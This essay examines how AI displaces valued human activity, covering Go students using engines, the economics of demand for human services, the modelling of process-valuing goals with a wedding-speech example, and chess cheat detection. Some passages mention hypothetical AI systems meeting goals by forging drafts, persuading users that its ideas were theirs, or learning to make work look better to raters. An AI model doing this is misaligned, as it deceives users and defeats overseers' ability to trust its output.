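The statement had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, so the worry extends far beyond the medallists. But the signatories were self-selected, and the 25 who wrote the statement had built their careers on work that AI now threatens. Another medallist, Tim Gowers, published his reasons for not signing.

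Some hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games from the finished programs have already lost the activity they shared. Rebuilding a game used to take teams of volunteers years. AI agents are good at it because they can automatically check their work against the original. On 15 October 2026, the people who ran decomp.dev, a website for the hobby, announced that they were closing it. They said AI had broken the community side of the work, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026).

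Chess survived much stronger machines, but volunteer projects to rebuild video games did not. One difference is that chess players start again with every game, and the rules keep engines out, while a particular video game only needs to be rebuilt once. If one volunteer uses an AI to finish it, the others can still do the work by hand, but nobody needs their contribution anymore.

Open problems in mathematics are similar. Scholze can choose to think without AI, but he can't stop someone else from using it to solve his problem first. Hurka thinks an activity is better when it produces something of real use, which helps explain why working on a solved problem might feel like a poor substitute for working on an open one.

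### In the moment and afterwards

The Go students show that people can make a choice in the moment that they don't endorse later. They set out to play a game themselves but looked at the engine when the game got hard, and some later confessed.

Some evidence suggests that players who used engines in online tournaments were mostly giving in to an impulse rather than making a considered choice. During the pandemic, the organisers of important online tournaments made players use cameras. A determined cheat could easily have got around them, but Vazquez Nuñez reports that they stopped almost all engine use. Such a small obstacle shouldn't have changed the minds of players who had carefully decided to use an engine.

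But these games were in prestigious tournaments, not the school's practice league, so players may have taken them more seriously or feared the disgrace of being caught. Measuring the cameras' effect would require adding them to some practice games and not to others.

The same temptation affects people learning other skills. In an interview in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026), Kwon Hyunwoo, a doctoral student in mathematics, says that students need to struggle with exercises and that having a language model beside them is too tempting. One reply to Vazquez Nuñez quotes a writing teacher whose student had asked an AI to check the grammar of a story. The AI offered line edits, then structural edits, then a complete rewrite, and the student accepted them all. She told the class that she loved writing stories and hated having used AI.

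This student accepted every offer, so she would look like a satisfied customer in usage data. A survey of what she wanted from writing would have pointed the other way. The survey seems closer to the truth in her case, but what people say later isn't always more reliable than what they choose at the time. She was in tears, speaking to a teacher who had just caught her, and the Go students were also confessing to teachers who plainly disapproved. Some people may also regret doing work themselves, such as spending weekends formatting footnotes by hand.

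It would help to ask people what they want before they are tempted. The school could have offered students a way to lock their engines until each game ended. If most had accepted, their glances at the second monitor would look like lapses, but if most had refused, the teachers may have cared more about unaided play than the students did.

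## Economic models of the demand for human involvement

People can keep playing Go or writing poems without pay, but to earn a living from work that a machine does better, they need buyers who will pay to have a person involved. Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, argued in April 2026 that AI will increase this spending by making people richer. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, the economist Philip Trammell accepts that richer people buy more human services, but expects AI to keep inventing things they would rather have.

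### How cheap goods could create human jobs

The share of American workers who farm fell from about 40 percent in 1900 to less than 2 percent now. Machinery made food cheap, and because people could eat only so much, they spent the savings on manufactured goods and later on services. Farming shrank as a share of the economy while producing more food than ever.

Imas expects AI to do to many other industries what machinery did to farming:

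1. AI makes commodities cheaper. By a commodity, he means a product whose buyers don't care who made it.
2. People can buy more with the same money, so their real income rises.
3. They spend much of the gain on what he calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services whose value lies partly in a person having provided them. He includes nursing, teaching, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as handmade goods and live performance.
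4. Workers move to where the money goes.

The argument depends on how people spend the gain. Economists describe this with *income elasticity*, the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by 1 percent. If people earn 1 percent more and spend 1.5 percent more on restaurants, restaurants have an income elasticity of 1.5 and take a growing share of spending. Anything with an elasticity below 1 takes a shrinking share. Economists call demand *nonhomothetic* when the mix of what people buy changes with income.

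Imas has a psychological reason to expect a high elasticity for human services. In his experiments on exclusivity, people offered more for things that others wanted and couldn't have. The wish to have more than others is never fully satisfied, so this kind of demand shouldn't run out as incomes rise. This reasoning works well for tailored suits and original paintings but less well for nursing, a much larger occupation than tailoring, since few patients enjoy having a nurse more because someone else has none.

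He also points to Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had persuaded customers to stay longer. Seats and ceramic cups don't need a barista, so we can't tell how much of this effect came from the extra baristas.

A second force, Baumol's cost disease, pushes in the same direction. A haircut takes about as long as it did in 1960, but barbers' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where each worker now produces far more, or too few people would become barbers. Haircuts therefore get more expensive compared with televisions. If people still get almost as many haircuts, they spend a larger share of their money on them. The effect is called a disease because it makes schools and hospitals cost more every year, but Imas welcomes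 it because the extra money pays people's wages.

He claims that jobs and spending in rich countries will shift towards the relational sector, and that this sector will be big enough to keep labour's share of national income well above zero, though he thinks that share may well fall.

### What the 75 percent measures

Economists call the movement of work and spending between sectors *structural change*. Imas attributes over 75 percent of it to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. He takes these figures from *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021), which uses postwar data from 39 countries.

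Comin and colleagues put the figure at over 75 percent in a July 2019 draft and over 73 percent in a June 2020 draft. In the later draft, price changes alone account for 27 percent of the within-country variation that the model predicts in services employment relative to manufacturing, and income changes alone account for 84 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent because the two effects aren't independent and partly offset each other. Comin and colleagues get the 73 percent for income by subtracting the 27 percent for prices from 100. For agriculture relative to manufacturing, income accounts for 98 percent.

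These are percentages of what the model predicts, not of what actually happened. The model's predictions for services vary only 57 percent as much as the real figures. The economist Timo Boppart found that income and prices mattered about equally in the United States. His method allows people to become less sensitive to the price of services as the economy grows, while Comin and colleagues hold that sensitivity constant. When they tried both methods on the same artificial data, Boppart's gave prices four times as much weight. The split between income and prices therefore depends heavily on the assumption about demand, though income matters a good deal under either assumption.

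Past spending on services is a poor guide to how much people value human involvement. Someone who queued for a bank teller in 1970 may have wanted only the cash. Richer people bought more services, but until recently most services needed a person, so the data can't separate the value people placed on human involvement from the value they placed on the result.

### A worked example

Suppose people spend 10 percent of their income on human services, with an income elasticity of 1.5. If real income quadruples, spending on human services rises by a factor of 4^1.5 = 8. Eight times the spending out of four times the income is twice the share, or 20 percent. In general:

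new share = old share × (new income / old income)^(elasticity − 1)

Trammell objects that growth also brings new machine-made goods. Suppose that each time income doubles, these goods take 30 percent of the share that human services would otherwise have had. Each doubling then multiplies the human share by 2^0.5 × 0.7 = 0.99, so it hardly changes.

| Real income | Elasticity 1.5, no new goods | Elasticity 1.5, new goods | Elasticity 1.14, no new goods | Elasticity 1.14, new goods |
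|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Doubled | 14.1% | 9.9% | 11.0% | 7.7% |
| Quadrupled | 20% | 9.8% | 12.1% | 5.9% |

The only number here based on data is 1.14, Comin and colleagues' estimate of the elasticity for services in the average country. At that elasticity, human services gain little even without competition from new goods, and they lose a lot when new goods compete with them.

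Comin and colleagues also found that the elasticity falls as countries get richer, from 1.29 in Tanzania to 1.04 in the Netherlands. It has to fall eventually, because no category of spending can grow faster than total spending forever. At a constant elasticity of 1.5, human services would take up all spending once income had risen a hundredfold.

The relational sector is only part of services, so its elasticity is unknown and could be well above 1.14. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas told Dwarkesh Patel that economists lack data on how demand responds to income and prices, and called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect it.

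### The things machines will make next

Trammell begins with the best case for human work. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods they consume and L the amount of human services. Machines can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as people can, and nobody needs human services to live well. But the supply of people stays at one unit each, while machines multiply. Since prices follow the value of one more unit, we can work out what share of spending goes to people.

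| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Once everyone has ten units of machine-made goods, another unit is worth almost nothing, so nearly all spending goes to human work. Trammell thinks standard economic models leave out this possibility because they treat all goods as a single "output".

He still doesn't expect it to happen, because the limit of 10 in the formula won't stay fixed. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. If AI keeps raising the limit fast enough, people will always want more machine-made things.

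The same process has happened on a smaller scale with soft drinks. Americans buy far more soda than they did in 1940, and only one company can make Coca-Cola, but its share of sales has fallen from over 50 percent to under 20 because rivals kept inventing other drinks. People may be more attached to human involvement than to a familiar taste, and Trammell grants that they still spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch bots.

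In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell adds a historical argument. He estimates that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, yet they still spend almost nothing on human performers. In the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6 percent.

This is better evidence against a large sector than against a high elasticity. At an elasticity of 1.5, a 200-fold rise in income would multiply the share of income spent on performers by about 14. If medieval people spent 0.05 percent of their income on singers and actors, the share today would be about 0.7 percent, which is still very small. Trammell gives no medieval figure, so we can't tell whether the share rose. But if a thousand years of growth produced a sector that small, performing jobs won't replace most of the jobs that AI takes.

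He also expects human services to take up more of people's time. A concert takes up an evening even if the ticket is free, so a person with something much better to do will stay away. Meals compete for appetite in the same way, and handmade furniture competes for space in the house. Time matters more for entertainment than for nursing, since a patient has to spend the time getting treated anyway.

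Other things besides human labour will stay scarce. Land, minerals and energy could take a growing share of income, as Imas also accepts. So could goods and services people buy to outdo each other, such as weapons and legal services.

### What the rich buy

Both economists cite Hubmer's *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (2023), which combines data on American households' spending with data on the labour behind each product, including labour further up the supply chain. Richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. Growth should therefore have raised labour's share of national income.

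In a 2018 draft, Hubmer estimates that this effect offset the replacement of workers by machines until the early 1980s. Until then, the price of equipment relative to consumer goods had fallen by about 3 percent a year; afterwards it fell by about 6 percent. Firms then replaced labour with capital faster than demand from richer customers could offset, and labour's share of income fell.

Imas concludes that growth shifts demand towards human work, even if technology has a stronger effect in the opposite direction. Trammell concludes that the effect of technology can outweigh that of growth, and that it did so partly because firms kept finding new uses for capital. These conclusions are compatible, but neither shows whether buyers care about human involvement. Legal clients, for example, pay for a great deal of labour, but most just want to win the case.

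Imas expects people to spend their spare money on human work again once commodities are cheap enough. The history of artisans seems to count against this, because incomes have risen enormously since 1800 and most weavers and cobblers have disappeared. He replies that a factory shirt met the basic need at a fraction of the price, and that most households were too poor to turn it down.

That could be true, but it makes his theory hard to test, because any decline so far can be explained as the stage before the recovery. Today's rich offer a partial test because they can already afford the human version. Imas notes that billionaires buy handmade clothes and food picked and prepared by hand. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

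Trammell answers that the rich of every period have bought more human services than other people of their time. Today's middle class is richer than the medieval rich, but arguably spends less on such services, because it can buy things that didn't exist then. The middle class of the future may likewise be richer than today's billionaires but spend less on human services. Imas replies that billionaires choose human work over mass-produced alternatives, which medieval lords didn't have. This is a fair point about suits, but it is weaker for nannies and housekeepers, because no machine can yet look after a toddler.

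Much of the disagreement is about what belongs in the relational sector. Imas thinks performers are the wrong example and counts education, care, hospitality and local services, which employ nearly 50 million Americans. Trammell concedes that if medicine and coffee are partly relational, the sector's share may have grown a lot. But the 50 million include everyone in those fields whose job machines can't yet do, and some of their customers would happily switch to a machine that could.

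In the interview with Patel, Imas describes a way to measure how much people value human involvement. A doctor's work includes filling in insurance forms, calling drug companies and talking to patients. AI could do all of it except telling patients their diagnosis and supporting them. Researchers could offer people this service and a fully automated one at various prices and see how much extra they would pay for the doctor. Conlon and Schwardmann found no such premium for computer games, but players, unlike patients, never meet the person who did the work.

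### A smaller share of a larger income

Workers can get richer while their share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox*, a working paper from January 2026, estimates that labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve industrialised countries studied, and that the fall in that share accounted for 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

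That doesn't guarantee that wages would rise if machines did nearly everything. Wages now make up about 60 percent of income, so call today's total income 100 and wages 60. Suppose income quadruples to 400, machines do everything outside human services, and all spending on human services goes to wages. If those services account for 20 percent of spending, total wages rise to 80. If they account for 9.8 percent, total wages fall to 39. At a steady share of 10 percent, income would have to reach 600 for wages to return to 60.

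*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (October 2026) formally models what happens to labour income as the set of tasks that need a person shrinks towards nothing. People lose tasks, but better tools make them more productive at the ones they keep. In these terms, Imas thinks the set will never be empty, because if a patient insists on a human nurse, nursing still needs a person, whatever machines can do.

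Governments pay for much of the world's nursing and teaching, so demand for them depends on budgets as well as on what patients and parents want. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models an economy with one sector that sells goods and another that provides publicly funded services. Workers move freely between the two and earn the same wage in both. The model assumes everyone has a job, so it can show where displaced workers go but not whether they spend years looking for work. If automation raises pay in private firms, a government has to match it to keep its nurses, so human care depends partly on whether taxpayers agree to fund it.

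### Stars or many workers

A singer can reach millions of listeners through recordings, so a few stars can take most of what people spend on music. A nurse can look after only a few patients at a time. The relational sector will therefore need many workers if people mainly want personal attention, but few if they mainly want someone to admire. Trammell warns that labour's share could stay above zero only because of some top entertainers, while everyone else's wages shrink as a share of the economy.

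Even plentiful jobs may pay poorly, since millions of people who lost other work might compete for them. Imas gives the example of American telephone operators. Companies automated their work between 1920 and 1940, and most found other jobs, but with lower pay and often less work than they wanted. The writer Clara Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, expects people to get relational jobs through people they know. The societies built on connections that she describes, from the court of Louis XIV to an Italian-American neighbourhood in 1950s Boston, put heavy pressure on their members to conform.

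Workers may lose some of the meaning in their work before they lose their jobs. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) presents a formal model in which a company could profit from publicly demonstrating a machine before licensing it, because the demonstration makes the human alternative less valuable. If wages adjust fully, employers have to pay more to compensate for the lost meaning. Otherwise, workers bear part of the loss. The designers in Conlon and Schwardmann's study felt slightly less pride after watching the AI, which may be an example of this loss.

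Several readers of Imas's essay objected that the gains from AI may go to a few owners, leaving most people unable to buy anyone's services. Concentrating income doesn't necessarily reduce total demand for human work, however. If two households each earn 100 and spend 10 of it on human services, they spend 20 in total. If one earns 200 and the other nothing, an income elasticity of 1.5 implies that the rich household spends about 28. But this assumes that rich households spend as large a share of their income as others do, and many of them save most of it.

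Patel points out that Mark Zuckerberg may hire martial arts instructors but holds most of his wealth in Meta shares. Trammell argues that people who never tire of accumulating will save the most and eventually own most of the wealth, so their preferences will determine what the economy produces. Imas replies that wealthy industrialists of the past used their fortunes to build libraries, and he expects the rich to consume more if abundant capital earns lower returns. Trammell thinks these accumulators haven't taken over the economy so far because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it.

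### Countries that sell commodities

Imas limits his argument to rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for the shift. Many poorer countries depend on making commodities for rich ones. If AI lets rich countries make those goods at home, poorer countries could lose their customers before they get richer. Comin and colleagues' elasticity of 1.29 for services in Tanzania means that demand there would move strongly towards services as incomes grew, but away from them if incomes fell.

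Personal services are also hard to export. A Nigerian factory can ship shirts to Germany, but a Nigerian nurse usually has to move there to treat German patients. Poor countries could still gain if cheap AI reaches them. In the interview with Patel, Imas notes that mobile banking is much more common in Nigeria than in Germany because Nigerians skipped an older stage of banking. Trammell recommends that poorer countries start buying shares in the companies that supply AI, either through a national fund or by subsidising their citizens' investments. Their people would then receive some of the income from AI, even if nobody abroad wanted to pay for their work.

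## How to state a goal when the way a thing is done matters

A woman asks an AI system to help her write a speech for her sister's wedding. She can easily say that it should be five minutes long, funny and free of clichés. Saying how much of it she wants to write herself is harder, but if she leaves that out, the system will probably write the whole thing. Many people are now in a similar position. Axios' *AI do?* (2026) reports that over a third of engaged couples use AI in their wedding planning, nearly double the share a year earlier.

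### Results and histories

A goal can refer only to a result, or also to its history, meaning the steps that led to it and who took them. Suppose the woman spends an evening writing her speech, or instead pastes in an AI's draft that happens to contain the same words. If the goal refers only to the text, both speeches meet it equally well, however sophisticated its measure of quality. Process value and provenance value depend on the history, so a goal that refers only to results leaves out both.

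She wants to have written the speech herself, and a goal about results doesn't ensure that, even if it mentions the traces her evening of writing leaves, such as early drafts and her memory of working on them. Those traces are only evidence that she wrote it, and a system could meet the goal by forging drafts or persuading her that its ideas were hers. Goals about control have the same weakness. If the goal is for a family to end up in charge of its own finances, an AI could meet it by taking them over for ten years and then handing them back.

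Standard training methods make it awkward to score a history. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a sum of rewards, one for each step:

total = R(situation 1, action 1) + R(situation 2, action 2) + …

Each reward depends only on the current situation and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no reward of this kind can express certain tasks. For example, the woman may want a joke in her speech only if she thought of it herself. If the system's description of the situation includes only the current draft, the reward for adding the joke can't depend on who thought of it.

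Logging who made each suggestion would fix this, because the log would be part of the situation, but somebody has to decide what goes in it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that without such careful preparation, rewards given at each step can't easily express even the wish to keep a promise.

Scoring whole histories avoids this limit but makes the goal very hard to learn from behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A preference for apples might explain these purchases, but a goal that awards one point for buying exactly ten apples and then two oranges, and nothing for anything else, explains them equally well. That goal is useless for next week's shopping. A practical goal has to reduce the history to a few features that matter.

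### The wedding speech in numbers

Suppose the speech's value to the woman is

value = q + w·a − c·e

Here q is the quality of the text out of 10, a is the share of the speech that is her own, and e is her effort, with a and e between 0 and 1. The weight w is how much she cares about the speech being hers, and c is how much she dislikes the effort. Let w = 5 and c = 1.

| How she gets the speech | Quality (q) | Own share (a) | Effort (e) | Value |
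|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes it | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| She writes it alone | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 + 5 − 1 = 10 |
| AI coaches her | 8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 8 + 4 − 0.6 = 11.4 |

Coaching is best for her, although the AI's own speech has the best text. Better AI prose alone wouldn't change this, because even a perfect AI speech would score only 10.

The answer does change with w:

| How much she cares (w) | AI writes it | Alone | Coached |
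|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **9** | 5 | 7.4 |
| 2 | **9** | 7 | **9** |
| 5 | 9 | 10 | **11.4** |
| 12 | 9 | **17** | **17** |
| 15 | 9 | **20** | 19.4 |

If w is below 2, she should let the AI write the speech. Most people probably have a w near zero for the email that confirms the caterer. Someone who cares a lot but hates writing can also be right to delegate. With w = 5, the AI's speech is the better choice once c is above 5. If she enjoys writing, c is negative, and if it is below −2.5, she should turn down even the coaching.

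Measuring her share is harder than the formula suggests. She might read the AI's speech, like it and click "accept", but *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that having the final choice over an AI's output doesn't by itself establish control over what the AI does. The Go students who approved an engine's moves also had the final choice. Counting the words she typed isn't a much better measure, since she could retype the AI's speech.

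It would make more sense to count the parts she cares about. Wheeler and colleagues found that people would delegate some parts of a task and keep others. For help with emotional distress, one participant wanted only "a sounding board". The woman may want to choose the stories about her sister but not care who writes the sentences that link them. If the stories make up 80 percent of what matters to her, and she supplies them all while the AI does the rest, then a = 0.8.

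The guests have an interest in this too. University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes six studies in which Scott Claessens and colleagues asked 3,935 British participants to judge people who used AI for various tasks. People who used it for wedding vows, love letters or apologies seemed less caring and less authentic, even if they finished the writing themselves and were honest about using AI. Participants objected much less to AI-written code or schedules. Emily Collins, in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, mentions a newlywed who was deeply hurt when she discovered that ChatGPT had written her partner's vows.

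If guests object to any use of AI, they won't give the woman credit for the 80 percent that is hers. Suppose their disapproval lowers the value of the coached speech by p points. The speech is then worth 11.4 − p, and she should write alone if p is more than 1.4. She could avoid the disapproval by hiding the AI's help, but then guests who value hearing her own words would wrongly believe they were hearing them. The participants were judging strangers, though, and a sister may be more forgiving.

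### Raters who see only the text

Companies commonly train AI systems with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the system learns to produce answers that this model scores highly. Researchers usually assume that people choose the better answer most of the time but make mistakes, more often when the two are close:

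chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not effort. A rater who sees only the text scores the AI's speech 9 and the coached speech 8, and chooses the AI's about 73 percent of the time. If the rater knew the history and shared the woman's values, the coached speech would score 11.4 and the AI's speech would win only about 8 percent of the time. Collecting a million text-only ratings wouldn't fix this, because it would only make the estimate of the wrong goal more precise.

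Raters can't be expected to work out how something was made, since people are poor at telling AI work from human work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that training on human ratings can go wrong when raters see only part of what happened, and that the system can learn to make its work look better than it is. A rater who likes personal touches might reward a speech for a moving childhood memory that the AI invented.

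Companies could show raters the log as well as the text. Raters could then take her share into account, but they would still apply their own w instead of hers.

### Estimating how much people care

A system could try to learn w from her choices. In the example, if she chooses coaching over the AI's speech, w must be above 2. If she would also choose the AI's speech over writing alone, w must be below 4. This works only if the system already knows q, a, e and c, and if her choices reflect what she wants.

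Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, estimated a similar weight for jobs. They asked 200 people to play managers and assign projects to a human or an AI worker. Participants knew how accurate each worker would be and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with the alternative task. The researchers then fitted this model:

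chance of choosing the human = σ(constant + 0.09 × human's accuracy lead + 0.03 × human's enjoyment)

Collins and colleagues found that, for participants, 3.46 points of human enjoyment made up for one point of accuracy. If the human was 10 points less accurate than the AI, the human's enjoyment of the project had to be about 35 points to offset the difference. Participants gave enjoyment more weight when the human would dislike the project than when the human would like it.

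In a second study, 600 people also knew how much was at stake in the project. Offsetting one point of accuracy took 2.96 points of enjoyment at low stakes, 4.03 at medium stakes and 6.11 at high stakes. This fits the idea that people should get to do what they enjoy unless someone else badly needs the result.

But the participants were deciding for imaginary employees and lost nothing if a project failed. A real manager might give enjoyment less weight, and the workers might give it more. Enjoyment is also only part of process value, since someone can dread writing a speech and still want to have written it themselves.

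Collins and colleagues gave the same decisions to 21 language models. At low stakes, 17 weighed enjoyment more heavily than people did. At high stakes, 19 weighed it less heavily than people did, and in five, enjoyment never overrode accuracy. An AI system that relies on its own judgment to estimate w could therefore guess too high or too low.

Asking people what they value has problems too. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared people's reasons for wanting help with emails with the emails they actually wanted help with. They often mentioned quality and personalisation, but neither predicted their choices. The paper suggests that people give professional-sounding reasons because they are embarrassed to say they want to avoid mental effort. If so, surveys will overstate w and understate c. Abel and Johnson's readers also said they would pay more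 for human writing but didn't. In the speech example, a survey answer that put w at 5 would favour coaching, but if her choices implied a w of 1, she should let the AI write the speech.

A system can also learn from earlier conversations how a user wants work done. *ProcessPrefBench* (2026) tests whether an assistant can do this and apply the user's standards to a different task. In one case, a user explained in April how to analyse a product, then asked about another product six weeks later without repeating the standard. The assistant should apply the same standard without carrying over irrelevant details from the earlier conversation. The test covers only two users and focuses on research and decisions, so it can't show how well assistants would learn which parts of a wedding speech someone wants to write themselves.

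*Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that tries to infer the motives behind what users do. Motives should carry over to new situations better than a list of past choices. If the woman has spent weeks rewriting birthday cards by hand, the system might predict that she'll want to write her own speech. The prediction could be wrong, and people may find it unsettling for a computer to make such predictions about them.

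### Choices people regret

Even a perfect record of her choices could mislead if she later regrets them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that they might lead users to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions that conflicted with their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in conversations about relationships or lifestyle.

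In roughly 50 cases, users sent partners or relatives messages written entirely by Claude, and often regretted it at once, with comments such as "it wasn't me". We can't tell from these cases how common regret is, because the researchers could see it only when users mentioned it in the same conversation, and users whose messages were well received had less reason to come back.

Users can also rate conversations with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm got a larger share of thumbs up than average. But the share was well below average where users had acted on Claude's words or judgments and often regretted it. Ratings given before the message goes out can therefore differ greatly from those given afterwards.

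Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts raters' choices during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to get an AI to take over a user's judgment. Having the model pick the best of up to 32 answers barely changed how often the chosen answer took over the user's judgment. Training on ordinary preferences may not make this problem worse, but it doesn't seem to fix it.

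### When everyone else delegates

People may also hand work they would rather do themselves to an AI because their rivals are using one. Suppose two freelance writers compete for a contract worth 12 points to each, and each would get 5 points of satisfaction from writing their own pitch. An AI-written pitch always beats a human-written one, and two pitches of the same kind are equally likely to win.

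| | Rival writes alone | Rival uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| You write alone | 6 + 5 = 11 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| You use AI | 12 | 6 |

Each writer gets more points by using AI, whatever the rival does, so both use it and get 6 points each. If neither had used it, each would have got 11. Their choices show only that they value writing the pitch themselves at less than 6 points, but a system that ignored the competition might conclude that they didn't value it at all.

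Neither writer can solve this by telling an assistant how much they care, because if one holds back, the other gets the contract. They need a rule that binds both, like the ban on engines during chess games. Wedding speeches have less of this problem because the guests giving them aren't competing for a contract.

Across a whole economy, the same pressure could reduce people's influence over more than their own work. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI might push people out of the roles through which they shape the economy and culture, a process they called *gradual disempowerment*. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete first against teams of humans and AI. If those teams win on efficiency but reflect human values less well in their work, important work could drift away from what people want, even though each person had a good reason to use AI.

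*Memetic Capture* (2026) adds that people form their values through culture, so AI-made culture could change what they want from politics and the economy. In that case, w would also change over time. Someone who grows up hearing only AI-written speeches might never learn to care who wrote them. The paper describes a spiral in which distorted culture leads to bad politics, then bad regulation and faster adoption of AI. The spiral has many steps and could stop at any of them, for example if voters who disliked the results demanded stricter rules.

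### Whose preferences should count?

The simplest policy is to give people what they choose. It requires no theory of what is good for them, and it protects them from experts who think they know better. But it treats choices people make under pressure from rivals, or regret an hour later, as if they were considered wishes.

Another policy is to follow considered preferences, meaning what people would want if they were well informed and had time to think. This would give the right answer for users who regretted their messages. *Position* (2026) goes further and argues that AI should serve people's aspirations, because even coherent and legitimate preferences can lead societies into dysfunction. But someone has to decide which preferences are aspirations and which are flaws.

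Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out a harder problem. People's preferences can change without becoming better informed. Someone might take up an art partly to learn to appreciate it. The woman might write her own speech and discover a love of writing, or let AI write for her for ten years and stop missing it. She could be equally well informed in both cases, so more information wouldn't help an assistant decide which preference to serve.

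They propose that AI systems should instead follow norms that suit their role and that the people affected would agree on. In their view, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, and helps with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best. It also respects the values behind a request and the interests of other people.

Norms can explain why the same division of work is fine in one setting and not in another. Politicians often read speeches that someone else wrote, and few voters mind, but wedding guests expect the memories in a best man's speech to be his own. An assistant that knows nothing about a user could start from these expectations.

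But norms change, and the norms about AI at weddings may be changing now. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that some norms are oppressive and leave it to society to decide what a good assistant should do. I think norms work best as a first guess, which a person's own considered wishes can override when nobody else has much at stake. The woman can decide how much effort to put into her speech, but a Go student who secretly uses an engine is also deciding for an opponent who wanted to play a person.

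### The charge of paternalism

The obvious objection is that the woman asked for a speech, and an AI that gives her writing lessons instead is treating her like a child. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which proposes that AI should support human flourishing, raises the question of when a system may put a user's long-term good ahead of what they say they want, and who gets to define that good. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviews 94 papers and criticizes the field for treating people as unreliable sources on their own preferences, a trend it calls "alignment without humans".

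The objection is right about an AI that insists on coaching. Sharma and colleagues worry about delegation, but they say an AI that substitutes its own value judgments for the user's also risks disempowering them, however good its intentions. They don't think deferring to an AI or losing a skill is always harmful. Someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars hasn't necessarily lost any control over their life.

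But an AI that writes the whole speech without asking is also assuming something, that w is below 2. The system has to act on some guess about how much she cares, so no option is neutral. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, aims to maximise users' autonomy where this is safe and feasible. But writing the speech on request and helping her write her own both respect her autonomy, so appealing to autonomy doesn't settle which the AI should do.

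*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes a standard under which AI help is good if it gives people more real opportunities to pursue their own plans, without paternalism or deception. If someone asks an AI to write a speech, offering coaching that she can refuse meets this standard, but refusing to write the speech doesn't.

The best reply to the charge is that the system can ask. Suppose it thinks her w is equally likely to be 1 or 5. The AI's speech is worth 9 either way. Coaching is worth 8.2 if w is 1 and 11.4 if w is 5, or 9.8 on average. If the system asks first and then does whichever is better, the average is (9 + 11.4) / 2 = 10.2. That is 0.4 points more than coaching without asking, so asking is worthwhile if the nuisance of the question is less than 0.4 points.

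If the system is already 90 percent sure her w is 5, the same calculation gives a gain of only 0.08 points, and it should probably just offer to coach her. One short question about a wedding speech is easily worth asking, but a questionnaire before every email would be a nuisance, and people would soon click through it without reading.

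## Designs that keep people in charge of the activity

The right design depends on what it has to protect, whether that is a fair contest, a worthwhile opponent, the growth of a skill or the user's own choices. An assistant can find out how much of a wedding speech someone wants to write by asking one question. Chess is harder, because a player's wish to play unaided is little use if the opponent is using an engine.

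### Rules against engine help

Chess and Go organisers ban engines during play. In a tournament hall, officials can enforce the ban by searching players for phones. Online, a player may have an engine open in another window, so chess sites rely heavily on statistics to detect cheating.

The usual test compares a player's moves with an engine's and asks whether they agree more often than they should at that player's rating. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan, who has developed such tests for FIDE, also takes account of how obvious the engine's move is in each position. A simplified version is:

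z = (matches observed − matches expected) / standard deviation

Suppose an honest player has a 50 percent chance of matching the engine on each of 200 moves over five games. We would expect 100 matches, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.07. A total of 125 matches is 3.54 standard deviations above that (z = 3.54), and an honest player would score that high about once in 5,000 tries.

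At this threshold, a site that tests 100,000 honest players will flag about 20 of them. If the site also has 100 cheats and catches half, 20 of the 70 people it flags are innocent. A stricter threshold would flag fewer innocent players but miss more cheats. Careful cheats are hard to catch at any threshold. Someone who consults an engine on two moves a game would have found about half of those moves anyway, so five games produce only five extra matches with the engine's choices and a z-score of 0.7.

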